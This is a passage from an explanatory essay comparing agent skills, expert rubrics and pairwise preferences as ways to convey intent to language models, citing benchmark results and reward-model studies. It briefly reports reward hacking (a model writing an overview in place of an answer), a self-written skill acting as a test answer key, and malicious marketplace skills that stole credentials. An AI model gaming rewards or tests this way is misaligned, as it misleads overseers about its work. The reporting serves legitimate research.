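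The contractors liked GPT-3's answers least. They liked the answers more when the prompt included a few examples, more still after instruction tuning, and most after training on the comparisons. They preferred the final model's answers to those of a model trained only on demonstrations 73 percent of the time. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time, and they even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

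These results don't show that comparisons convey intent better than demonstrations, because the comparison stage started with a model that had already learned from demonstrations, and it used more human data. The test also measured preference, which that stage trained the model to satisfy. But contractors who had supplied no training data favoured InstructGPT about as often as those who had, so the model had not just learned the tastes of the people who trained it.

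The choice of demonstrations mattered more than their number. Ouyang and colleagues also tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of existing language tasks, using about a million examples from each. Both models did slightly worse than the one trained on fewer than 13,000 demonstrations. The researchers attribute this to public collections favouring tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering. These tasks made up about 18 percent of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent.

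InstructGPT could follow some instructions unlike those in its training. More than 96 percent of its training data was in English, yet the model could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about computer code. It was worse at noticing false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because few training prompts contained a false premise.

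Lambert (2025) describes instruction tuning as one of several training stages. Developers can also turn an expert's rubric into a reward or train a model on written principles.

### Procedures that an agent reads

An expert can also give a language model a written procedure without training the model. One way is to write an agent skill, which is a folder of instructions for an AI agent (a language model that can act through tools such as a file editor). Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and other companies' agents now use it too. The folder must contain a file that gives the skill's name, a one-line description and the instructions. It can also hold scripts, templates and reference documents.

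Skills are currently the most direct form of expert decomposition. The adviser's skill could list the steps for a late-return letter, explain which penalties the tax office may waive, and include a script that calculates the penalty. She could write the instructions in ordinary English, without fitting them into states and actions as Bonsai's customers had to.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, define a skill by four parts: a condition for when it applies, a policy, a condition for stopping, and an interface for calling it. The condition for when a skill applies resembles a validity region in a concept network, but an agent usually has to judge from a sentence whether it is met. The agent first sees only each skill's name and description, and opens the instructions if the skill seems useful.

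A poor description can make a skill useless even when its instructions are good. *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2026) reports a planning task on which agents failed every trial even though their skill contained the right instructions. The description hadn't prompted them to open it. When only the description was rewritten, they opened the skill and passed every trial.

### How much curated skills help

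In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the value of skills on 87 tasks in eight domains, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science. They estimated that a human specialist would need more than an hour for 81 of the tasks. Each task comes with curated skills, which people selected and checked, and a program that tests the result. The skills had to cover a class of problems, and an automated check rejected those that gave away file names or expected outputs from the task.

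The researchers tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to its files and tools. Each combination attempted each task three times with skills and three times without. Skills raised the average pass rate by 16.6 percentage points, from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. Every combination improved, with gains ranging from 4.1 to 25.7 points. Jiang and colleagues give the average gain in an earlier version of the benchmark as 16.2 points.

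One task asked agents to find flood risks in records of river flow. Without a skill, they improvised statistical methods and passed 1.9 percent of the time. With a skill that named the probability distribution the US Geological Survey uses for floods and explained how to fit it, they passed 68.5 percent of the time. An expert can convey this in a few lines, but a model that doesn't know the convention can't infer it from the data.

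The average gain probably overstates how much a typical skill would help. Reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and Li and colleagues chose skills from the top quarter by quality. The roughly two million skills they counted in circulation scored 6.2 out of 12 on their quality scale, compared with 10.1 for those in the benchmark. They also did not test whether irrelevant text of the same length would have any effect.

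Tasks with more skills or longer documentation gained less. Tasks with one to three skills gained 18 to 19 points, those with four or more gained 10, and the five with the longest documentation gained less than one. But these figures compare different tasks, so they don't show that shortening a particular skill would improve it.

On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with skills than without them. The largest fall was 7.4 points, or four fewer passes in 54 attempts, which could easily be chance. Li and colleagues nevertheless found plausible causes in the records of such attempts. Some skills led agents to use an elaborate method when a simple one would have worked, and others recommended software that the agents couldn't debug. An expert might have good reasons to use the elaborate method, but whoever writes the skill needs to specify when a simpler one is acceptable.

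Real agents may also have many irrelevant skills to choose from. In SkillsBench, agents usually found the ones they needed. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) made this harder by letting agents decide which skills to load and then adding distracting ones from a collection of 34,000. Performance dropped substantially, even though the curated skills were still available.

### Skills that models write for themselves

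If a model already knows the procedure, it might be able to write its own skill. Li and colleagues tested this with three combinations of model and harness. One session read the task and wrote skills for it without solving it, and a new session then attempted the task with only those skills. The pass rates were:

| Harness and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
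| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Curated skills added 18.2 to 24.8 points, while self-written skills left the agents 8.1 to 11.5 points below their scores with no skills.

In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini runs that Li and colleagues audited, the agent never opened the self-written skills. This explains why the skills didn't help, but leaving them unopened shouldn't have lowered performance by 11 points. Missing runs, if they count as failures, could account for only one to three points of the fall, so much of it remains unexplained.

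The Claude Code runs had clearer problems. In one, writing the skill took up the whole attempt. In another task, involving a scanned 3D object, the self-written skill stated emphatically that the measurements were in millimetres. Agents followed it without question and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand, according to the test. The curated skill included a warning against this assumption.

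Other studies found smaller effects. Jiang and colleagues report a fall of only 1.3 points in the earlier version of SkillsBench. *FinSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark for investment management, found that agents loaded their self-written skills in 97.7 percent of runs (excluding one model) but rarely became more accurate. The evidence that these skills add little is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do serious harm. *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that the SkillsBench agents wrote their skills after seeing the task and used them immediately. That setup doesn't test whether a model could write a useful library in advance.

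### Skills that improve through feedback

Models wrote all of these skills without feedback from tests of whether they worked. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) added that feedback. Its optimizer is an agent that starts with a nearly empty skill and reads the records of other agents trying to use it on training tasks. It diagnoses their failures, writes a revised skill, scores the revision with the tasks' tests and submits it to a reviewer that has not seen the optimizer's reasoning. It can try up to four revisions per skill. The optimizer's own instructions are also a skill, which it improved beforehand in the same way.

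Tao and colleagues tested the results on 83 SkillsBench tasks using the model GPT-6 Luna:

| Domain (number of tasks) | No skills | Human-curated | Skill∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All domains (83) | 45.5% | 56.4% | 60.7% |
| Mathematics (5) | 36.0% | 40.0% | 92.0% |
| Software engineering (14) | 40.0% | 47.1% | 65.7% |
| Media (9) | 55.6% | 68.9% | 84.4% |
| Industrial systems (11) | 23.6% | 41.8% | 47.3% |
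| Office work (14) | 68.6% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Natural science (14) | 50.0% | 67.1% | 57.1% |
| Finance (9) | 28.9% | 37.8% | 26.7% |
| Cybersecurity (7) | 51.4% | 68.6% | 51.4% |

The optimizer's overall lead over the human-curated skills is 4.3 points, or 18 more passes in 415 attempts. Without the five mathematics tasks, the lead shrinks to about one point. When the optimizer used its original instructions instead of the improved ones, attempts with its skills passed 55.9 percent of the time, about the same as with the human-curated ones. Still, the optimized skills also did better overall when Tao and colleagues changed the model and when they changed the harness.

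In cybersecurity and finance, the optimized skills did no better than no skill. These are small groups of tasks, and the ranking sometimes changed with a different model or harness. But human-curated skills did best in natural science in all three set-ups, though only narrowly in two. Specialist conventions like the flood method may be hard to discover by trial and error.

### What this says about the need for experts

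The optimized skills still drew on human expertise. Zhang and colleagues made the training tasks by changing the data in SkillsBench tasks while keeping the same kinds of tests and outputs. The optimizer could read the training tasks' tests and reference solutions, whose original versions came from SkillsBench contributors. Those contributors had therefore supplied a good deal of information about what a correct result looks like, even though they hadn't written the optimizer's procedure. An accountancy firm without such tests would first need an expert to write them.

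In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with an earlier model, access to tests was not enough by itself. One method could read the training tests but had other models grade its drafts. With its skills, the model passed 33.9 percent of the time, compared with 29.9 percent without skills. SkillEvolver tried its drafts on the training tasks and revised them using the real test results, which raised the pass rate to 56.9 percent. Each skill cost $3.92 on average to produce, so automatic revision could save an expert a lot of writing where good tests exist.

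Feedback can also produce a written procedure that misgeneralizes. SkillEvolver learned to fill in forms by practising on a medical intake form, and its skill instructed agents to leave blank any field the case description didn't mention. That was right for the medical form, but the test used a California small claims form, on which some boxes need an active "no" even if the description doesn't mention the topic. Agents passed all four trials without the skill and failed all five with it. A second round of practice on the medical form reinforced the rule.

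Pass rates are also weak evidence of whether a system does what people want when nobody has written a test for it. A test for client letters might check only the deadline and the penalty, so a skill optimized against it would lose no points for promising clients that their appeals will succeed. Even a deliberate test may misstate its author's intent. SkillsBench later changed its test for the 3D object to also accept answers that assumed millimetres, the assumption that had made the self-written skill fail.

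The clearest success for a self-written skill raises a similar concern. On a task to fix an unstable web page, Claude Code passed every time with its own skill and never with the curated one. The self-written skill named the faulty components and listed the page elements that the test would check. Li and colleagues call it an answer key because it would be little help on another page.

### Reading a procedure and training it into the weights

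A skill changes what the model reads, while training changes the model. If θ stands for the model's weights, the possibilities are:

- With neither, the model answers according to P_θ(answer | task).
- With a skill, it answers according to P_θ(answer | task, skill). The weights are the same, and removing the file restores the original behaviour.
- After training on the procedure, it answers according to P_θ′(answer | task). The new weights θ′ affect its behaviour whether or not anyone supplies the text.

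The adviser can read a skill to find out why a letter went wrong, and she can correct the skill with one edit. Anyone who opened the form-filling skill could have found the rule about blank fields and deleted it. If training had put the same rule into the weights, it would have shown up only in the forms the system filled in, and removing it would probably have required new examples and more training.

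However, the agent has to find and read the skill every time. The instructions in a typical skill are about 1,200 tokens long, and they have no effect if the agent doesn't open them. Agents may also read skills written by people whose intentions differ from the user's. Jiang and colleagues describe a campaign that placed nearly 1,200 malicious skills in a marketplace and stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

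Skills also depend on earlier training. A model that had learned only to predict text might continue the adviser's list of steps instead of following it. Li and colleagues note that Anthropic's Claude models have had training related to the skills format, which may help them use it. Training can also teach a system a procedure that began as text, as in CoachSI, where robots learned to work without the coach's step-by-step instructions.

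Written procedures and training are likely to work together when a model drafts a tax firm's letters. A written procedure, or skill, can include a step for checking whether the tax office may waive a penalty. If the adviser never wrote down how to address the family of a client who has died, the tone of that letter will depend on what the model learned in training.

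## Expert rubrics compared with expert preferences

An agent skill describes how to do a task, while a rubric describes what the finished work should contain. Rubrics are the easiest form of expert decomposition to compare with pairwise preferences because experts can use either method to judge the same outputs.

### How a rubric becomes a score

To score an output with a rubric, a grader, now often a language model, answers yes or no for each of the weighted criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn these answers into a training reward with the formula

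r(x, y) = Σ wⱼ · cⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ, summing over every criterion j

Here x is the prompt, y is the output and wⱼ is the weight of criterion j. The value of cⱼ is 1 if the output meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by the total weight makes scores comparable between prompts with short and long rubrics. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives a more general version in which an output can earn partial credit for a criterion.

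One of Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics covers a question about a 65-kilogram man whose blood is dangerously acidic. By a standard formula, he needs 780 milliequivalents (mEq) of sodium bicarbonate. Correcting the acidity too quickly can harm him, so the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq in the first four hours. The table applies four of the rubric's seven criteria to two invented answers. Answer A works through the formula and recommends all 780 mEq at once, while answer B recommends 150 mEq over four hours and contains nothing else.

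| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 5 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 3 | Yes | No |
| Score | | 8/17 = 0.47 | 5/17 = 0.29 |

The dangerous answer wins, and Answer B comes out ahead only if the safe dose has a weight of more than eight. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) gives a travel-planning example in which the first response wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under one set of weights and the second wins by the same margin under another, although the yes-or-no judgments stay the same. An expert who lists the right criteria can therefore still convey the wrong intent by weighting them wrongly.

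OpenAI published HealthBench, a large collection of expert criteria, in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Language models generated most of the conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, so a response that does enough harm can score below zero (*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, 2026). Physicians also checked 29,511 responses against 34 widely applicable criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) counts 60,896 of these judgments and uses a sample of them to test an automated grader.

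Eleven yes-or-no judgments can carry up to 11 bits of information about an output, while a pairwise comparison carries at most one. But ranking outputs by the sum of their judgments discards most of that information, and the resulting order may be wrong.

### Lawyers using both methods

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected rubric scores and preferences from the same pool of lawyers. They took 30 tasks from a benchmark made by Harvey, a legal AI company. One task was to find the provisions in a services agreement that a change of control would trigger, and another was to draft counterarguments to a brief. Each task already had a rubric that legal experts had written and other legal experts had reviewed.

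To compare the methods, the researchers needed a standard of quality that didn't depend on either one. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write outputs at three levels by asking for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, decisive judgment and nuance. In any pair from different levels, one output was therefore meant to be better. The researchers deliberately kept the differences modest. GPT-5.4, used as a check, picked the excellent output over the good one 69 times out of 100.

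The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer saw one output from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in three pairs.

| | Preferences | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments collected | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the intended winner | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

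The rank correlation measures how well each method does when the researchers pool all the lawyers' judgments on a task. With three levels, it is 1 if the pooled order is right, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped and −1 if the order is reversed. The win rate measures individual judgments, and a tie between two rubric scores counts as half a win.

Preferences can have such a high rank correlation despite a modest win rate because they are pooled across lawyers. Each pair of levels on each task received about 17 comparisons. If every lawyer were independently right 66.9 percent of the time, a majority of 17 would be right about 93 percent of the time. The pooled preferences put 91 percent of the pairs in the intended order, compared with 57 percent for the averaged rubric scores. Adding lawyers would not necessarily improve the rubric result, because they would all use the same criteria.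 If those criteria reward something other than the intended qualities, the average score will converge on the wrong order.

### What the win rates mean in bits

The earlier formula for judges who make mistakes, 1 − H(p), gives at most about 0.08 bits per comparison for the preferences, at 66.9 percent, and about 0.005 for the rubric scores, at 54.2 percent. The preferences carried roughly 16 times as much information about the intended order of each pair. Three rubric scores also produce three pairs, so the median times can be compared directly. An hour of comparisons yields about 2.6 bits, roughly 40 times the 0.06 bits from an hour of rubric scoring.

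These figures are rough. The 95 percent confidence interval for the preference win rate runs from about 62 to 72 percent, which corresponds to 0.04 to 0.14 bits. The calculation also treats all judgments as equally reliable, but a learner that could identify the more reliable lawyers or pairs would get more information from the same data. Pairs from the same three outputs also overlap, as they did in InstructGPT's rankings. For rubrics, the calculation ignores how many points an output won by.

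It also counts only information about the order. According to *RubriX* (2026), the lawyers' rubric scores contain 17,365 yes-or-no judgments on checklist items and 2,782 counts of errors. A law firm could use these to learn that a memo omitted a deadline or misread a clause. With only the preferences, it would know that lawyers liked another memo better but would have to guess why.

### How much of the advantage was length

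The intended winner was the longer output in 99.3 percent of the original comparisons. A program that always chose the longer output would have easily outscored the lawyers, so a high win rate on this test doesn't require legal judgment.

Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 more comparisons. They kept each excellent output and had the model write a new version of the weaker one that was longer than the excellent output by about as much as the original had been shorter. The excellent outputs' win rate fell from 70.3 to 43.7 percent.

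Suppose that length contributes L percentage points to the original win rate, everything else contributes Q, and reversing the lengths changes only the sign of L. Then

70.3 = 50 + Q + L and 43.7 = 50 + Q − L

which gives an L of 13.3 and a Q of 7.0. Length therefore goes with about 66 percent of the original advantage of 20.3 points over chance. With lengths balanced, the excellent output would win about 57 percent of the time, which is worth only about 0.014 bits. The confidence interval for Q runs from 0.7 to 13.2 points, so almost none of the advantage might remain, or more than half of it.

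This does not prove that the lawyers were biased towards length. A longer legal memo may cover more exceptions, and rewriting the weaker outputs may have improved them. Comparing the 57 percent with the rubrics' 54.2 percent would also be unfair, because the researchers did not repeat the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed. Rubrics that reward completeness may also have benefited from length.

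### Whether the rubrics had a fair test

The rubrics came from the original benchmark and were not written to measure the six qualities that the researchers varied. Yang and colleagues matched 80 percent of 84 criteria from five of the rubrics to one of those qualities, but mostly to completeness. A rubric that checks whether a memo mentions each relevant clause may not measure how well the memo handles an ambiguity in one of them.

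The individual criteria distinguished poorly between the levels. About three-quarters of the criterion-by-criterion comparisons between outputs were ties. Even between excellent and intermediate work, the excellent output scored higher on a criterion only 14.1 percent of the time and lower 10.5 percent of the time. Removing penalties for errors made little difference to the lawyers' rankings. Better criteria might have produced a much better result, so the study is stronger evidence about these rubrics than about rubrics in general.

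The two methods differed in how outputs were presented as well as in their use of criteria. The lawyers who compared outputs saw two at once, while those who used a rubric scored them one at a time. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) separated these factors by having language models judge answers in 47 language varieties. With the same human-written rubric, GPT-4.1 identified the better answer, or a tie, 42 percent of the time when it scored answers separately and 59 percent when it scored them side by side. Adding the rubric raised accuracy by an average of 2.5 points for separate scoring and about one point for side-by-side scoring. If lawyers respond the same way, some of the advantage of comparison in JudgmentBench came from seeing both outputs, and a lawyer who applied the rubric to two memos at once might recover much of it.

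Narrow criteria can also be more consistent than broad ratings. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, a 2026 study of simulated consultations, ranked physicians and two AI systems on ten cases, each performed by two patient actors. Total scores on case-specific rubrics produced very similar rankings for both actors, while several broad ratings varied more. Those broad ratings scored single consultations, so the result supports specific criteria over vague scales but doesn't bear on pairwise comparisons.

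Preferences also had a smaller advantage among lawyers with at least 20 years' experience, with win rates of 55.7 percent for preferences and 50.6 percent for rubrics. This is somewhat surprising if comparisons work by drawing on knowledge that experts cannot articulate, because the most experienced lawyers should have the most of it. Only seven lawyers were in this group, so the difference may not mean much.

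Yang and colleagues then gave the same work to eight language models, and all eight had a higher win rate with preferences than with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the intended winner in 89 percent of pairs when stating a preference, but in only 47 percent when scoring by rubric. Its apparent lead over the lawyers may partly reflect length. The researchers did not test this for Opus, but surface features such as word count predicted GPT-5.4-mini's choices more accurately than they predicted the lawyers' choices.

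### What each method costs

At the median times, a lawyer can make about 31 comparisons or 13 rubric scores in an hour. Yang and colleagues value their annotators' time at $125 an hour for those recruited through a data company and $1,000 for those at large law firms. At these rates, a comparison costs about $4 or $32, and a rubric score about $10 or $79. Comparisons may be faster partly because annotators take shortcuts, such as favouring longer outputs.

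Comparisons also seem to save time on simpler work. In a test with eight people, *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found that comparing captions was slightly faster than rating them one at a time, even though it required about twice as much reading.

The JudgmentBench times do not include writing the rubrics. If a lawyer took an hour to write one, they could have made 31 comparisons in that time. The rubric could still be the better use of that hour if an automated grader can apply it to thousands of outputs. In one small training run in *Autorubric* (2026), using a model to grade answers against expert-curated criteria cost about $12. A reward model trained on preferences can also score any number of outputs, but it first needs enough comparisons to learn from.

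A rubric saves more work the more often it can be reused. HealthBench has criteria specific to each conversation, and in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, one generic list used for every prompt worked less well than a separate rubric for each prompt. The accountancy adviser might be able to use one rubric for hundreds of routine reminders, but a letter about an unusual penalty would probably need its own.

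### Training on rubrics

JudgmentBench tests how well people and models judge outputs, but does not train models on either set of judgments. Results from studies that do train models have often favoured rubrics or checklists, although language models wrote most of the criteria.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number of science prompts. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science rubrics, both using reference answers in place of an expert. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini graded them against the rubric. In the main baseline, GPT-4o-mini instead scored each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Training with rubrics gave relative gains over this baseline of up to 31 percent on HealthBench and 7 percent on a multiple-choice science test. None of the baselines learned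 from pairwise preferences.

A second experiment included human-written criteria. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Score from 1 to 10, using a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
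| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, using a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the grader a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points even without a rubric. The best model-written rubrics, which slightly outperformed the human-written ones, also drew on reference answers. This suggests that a good example answer can supply much of what an expert would otherwise write as criteria, not that a model can do without expert knowledge. HealthBench grades answers with rubrics, so it favours them to some extent, but the gain on the multiple-choice test shows that the benefit wasn't limited to this format.

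In the most successful method, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall score instead of using the weighted sum, so the criteria guided a holistic judgment. In another test, removing the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional raised the HealthBench score from 37.2 to 38.8 percent. These labels didn't help, but the bicarbonate example shows that weights can matter a great deal in individual cases.

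There is less evidence from training on criteria that people wrote. *AdvancedIF* (2025) reports that a training method built on expert-written rubrics significantly improved Llama 4 Maverick's ability to follow instructions. In the *Autorubric* run, the average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 on 81 prompts, but the researchers used the same prompts to choose the best version of the model, which tends to exaggerate the gain. Neither result shows how the model would have done with preferences from the same experts. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a system that doesn't need experts to write the criteria, because it learns them from the differences between expert writing and a model's own.

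### Checklists against reward models

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) come closer to comparing the two channels in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They used Qwen2.5-72B to write a checklist for each of 130,000 real user instructions. The model looked at answers of varying quality, listed the ways an answer could fail and gave each item a weight. The same model then graded pairs of answers from a smaller model against each item, and a program checked items such as required keywords.

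The researchers kept the 40 percent of pairs with the largest difference on any item, labelled the answer with the higher total as preferred, and trained the smaller model on these labels. The checklists thus produced pairwise preferences, and the experiment compared different ways of choosing the preferred answer. Two of the alternatives, Skywork and ArmoRM, were reward models trained on preference data. Another was the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist.

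| Source of the labels | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge without a checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Checklists | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The first two tests measure whether answers satisfy specific constraints, and the last two measure how often a judge prefers them to another model's answers. Only checklists improved results on every test, including a fifth, IFEval, on which both reward models made results worse. But Skywork, one of the reward models, did best on both tests of general preference. It led checklists on AlpacaEval by 8.6 points, or 4.4 after correcting for length, so length explains only part of the lead. The paper's title therefore overstates the result, because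 checklists were better only for following detailed instructions.

Checklists also had to be revised because, in early experiments, the model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, apparently a form of reward hacking. The researchers added a general requirement to address the request directly.

### How both sets of findings can hold

JudgmentBench's result in favor of preferences and the two training studies' results in favor of rubrics should not be tallied against each other, because the studies compare different things. JudgmentBench compares expert preferences with expert rubrics, Gunjal and colleagues compare rubrics with scores from a model, and Viswanathan and colleagues compare model-written checklists with general-purpose reward models. None of the three trains one model on experts' criteria and another on the same experts' preferences.

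A signal that predicts preferences well is also not necessarily useful in training. On a set of difficult chat examples, Skywork predicted which of two answers people had preferred with 90 percent accuracy, compared with 81 percent for checklists, but it trained a model that was worse at meeting detailed constraints. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that checklists reward a model for attending to the whole instruction, while other signals may let it score well by attending to only part. Preferences could likewise predict the ranking of legal memos better than rubrics but be worse at teaching a model to include every required clause.

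The results also depend on whether surface features point towards the better output. In JudgmentBench, they nearly always did, because better memos were longer. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs that are difficult to judge, including many in which the worse answer is much longer, better formatted or more confident. Reward models without rubrics did little better than chance. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human preference 56 percent of the time without a rubric, 58 percent with one it wrote itself and 85 percent with one that people wrote. This test uses the human preferences as the correct answers, so it shows that written criteria help models judge such pairs, but not whether people need them.

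In one of these pairs, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model's own rubric rewarded correct arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that assumed 3 percent. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), model-written rubrics tend to concentrate on features such as format and length and miss unstated requirements. The model-written rubrics in Gunjal and colleagues' study probably did better because the model had a reference answer showing what the question required.

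Rubrics suit tasks with requirements that a grader can easily check, such as stating a new deadline in a letter, while comparisons are more promising for tasks that depend on qualities such as a tactful tone.

A direct test would be to train one reward model on the lawyers' rubric scores and another on their preferences, then compare them on tasks that neither had seen. Yang and colleagues suggest this as a use for their data. The test outputs would need to include long, weak memos and short, strong ones, because otherwise a reward model that had learned only to favor longer memos would do very well.

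## How preference learning picks up the wrong feature, and what stated reasons change

As in the earlier box example, a reward model can fit a person's choices using the wrong feature. This does little harm while the model only ranks outputs like those in its training data. It becomes a problem when developers train another system to score well on the reward model, because the optimization itself causes a distribution shift towards outputs unlike any the person compared. In those outputs, the feature may no longer correlate with quality.

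Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, describe two ways a spurious feature such as length can gain weight. The preferred letters may be longer on average. The difference in length between two letters may also track their difference in clarity, which shifts some of clarity's weight to length. They prove for simplified models that more comparisons of the same kind do not remove this weight, because it comes from the structure of the data and not from a shortage of it. In a small neural network, accuracy on pairs with the correlation reversed stayed near 25 percent no matter how many comparisons they added.

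They also trained a language model to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while features like lobby size and building age were only correlated with the better hotel. The model chose correctly 92 percent of the time on new pairs of the same kind, but 64 percent of the time when the irrelevant features were correlated with the worse hotel instead. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, so the problem can occur even without one.

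### Accurate reward models that produce bad behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) describe *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* as the first systematic study of this failure. In their three simulated tasks, a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. A program used the true reward to choose the better trajectory in each of 52,326 pairs. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices, then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

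| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the reaching task, the reward model gave the failed behaviour an average score of 45 and the good behaviour a score of 3, so the robots had not simply failed to optimize the learned reward. In the failed behaviour, the arm folded up and spun very fast. Speed was slightly correlated with success in the training data, and spinning produced speeds far outside the range the reward model had been fitted to.

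In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour moving the spoon further back instead of closer to the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head and even behind it. Removing irrelevant features from the reward model's input greatly improved performance on the reaching task but did not help here, because the spoon's position relative to the mouth is relevant and the model had learned the wrong rule for using it.

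Simulated mistakes in the choices, such as flipping 10 percent of the labels, made the robots perform much worse, while the reward models' accuracy on new pairs stayed high. One reward model with 99.5 percent accuracy on held-out pairs produced worse behaviour than another with 98.5 percent, so a developer who picks the more accurate model may get worse behaviour.

A reward model also has trouble when it cannot observe what the person's choices depend on. In a separate feeding test, Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model. The robot learned to bring the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded 4 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent when the reward model could observe the food. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time without observing the food, so the missing information was needed to work out what the person wanted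 rather than to do the task.

Performance on the scratching task rose sharply when the researchers added a single input that recorded whether the robot had completed a scratching motion. Neither more comparisons nor a larger reward model was enough. The added input is a concept in the machine-teaching sense, and the reward model had failed to learn it from the positions and forces it already received.

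### How far to optimize a reward model

Over-optimization means pushing a system's score on a reward model so high that the true reward levels off or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by replacing human judges with a large "gold" reward model. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these choices. They could then optimize against one of the smaller models and check the gold score at every stage.

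In one method, best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the answers from the original model's using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If d is its square root, the gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model and its data. The score rises until d reaches α/2β and then falls, returning to its starting level at twice that distance. The formula was fitted on up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it also predicted results for up to 60,000. More comparisons and larger reward models both gave better gold scores, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance.

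Random error alone would not normally cause the fall. If a reward model's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers with higher scores would still raise the gold score on average, but by less than expected. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise had a different form or something else was wrong. One possible cause is a spurious feature, since optimizing for it can make answers worse.

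Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the number of comparisons. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the gain grows roughly with

√min(log M, K)

So the allowed divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. If the formula holds, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 25 percent. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the relationship explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the results. Both studies used an AI model in place of people, so neither includes the disagreements and shortcuts of human judges.

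### Length bias and sycophancy

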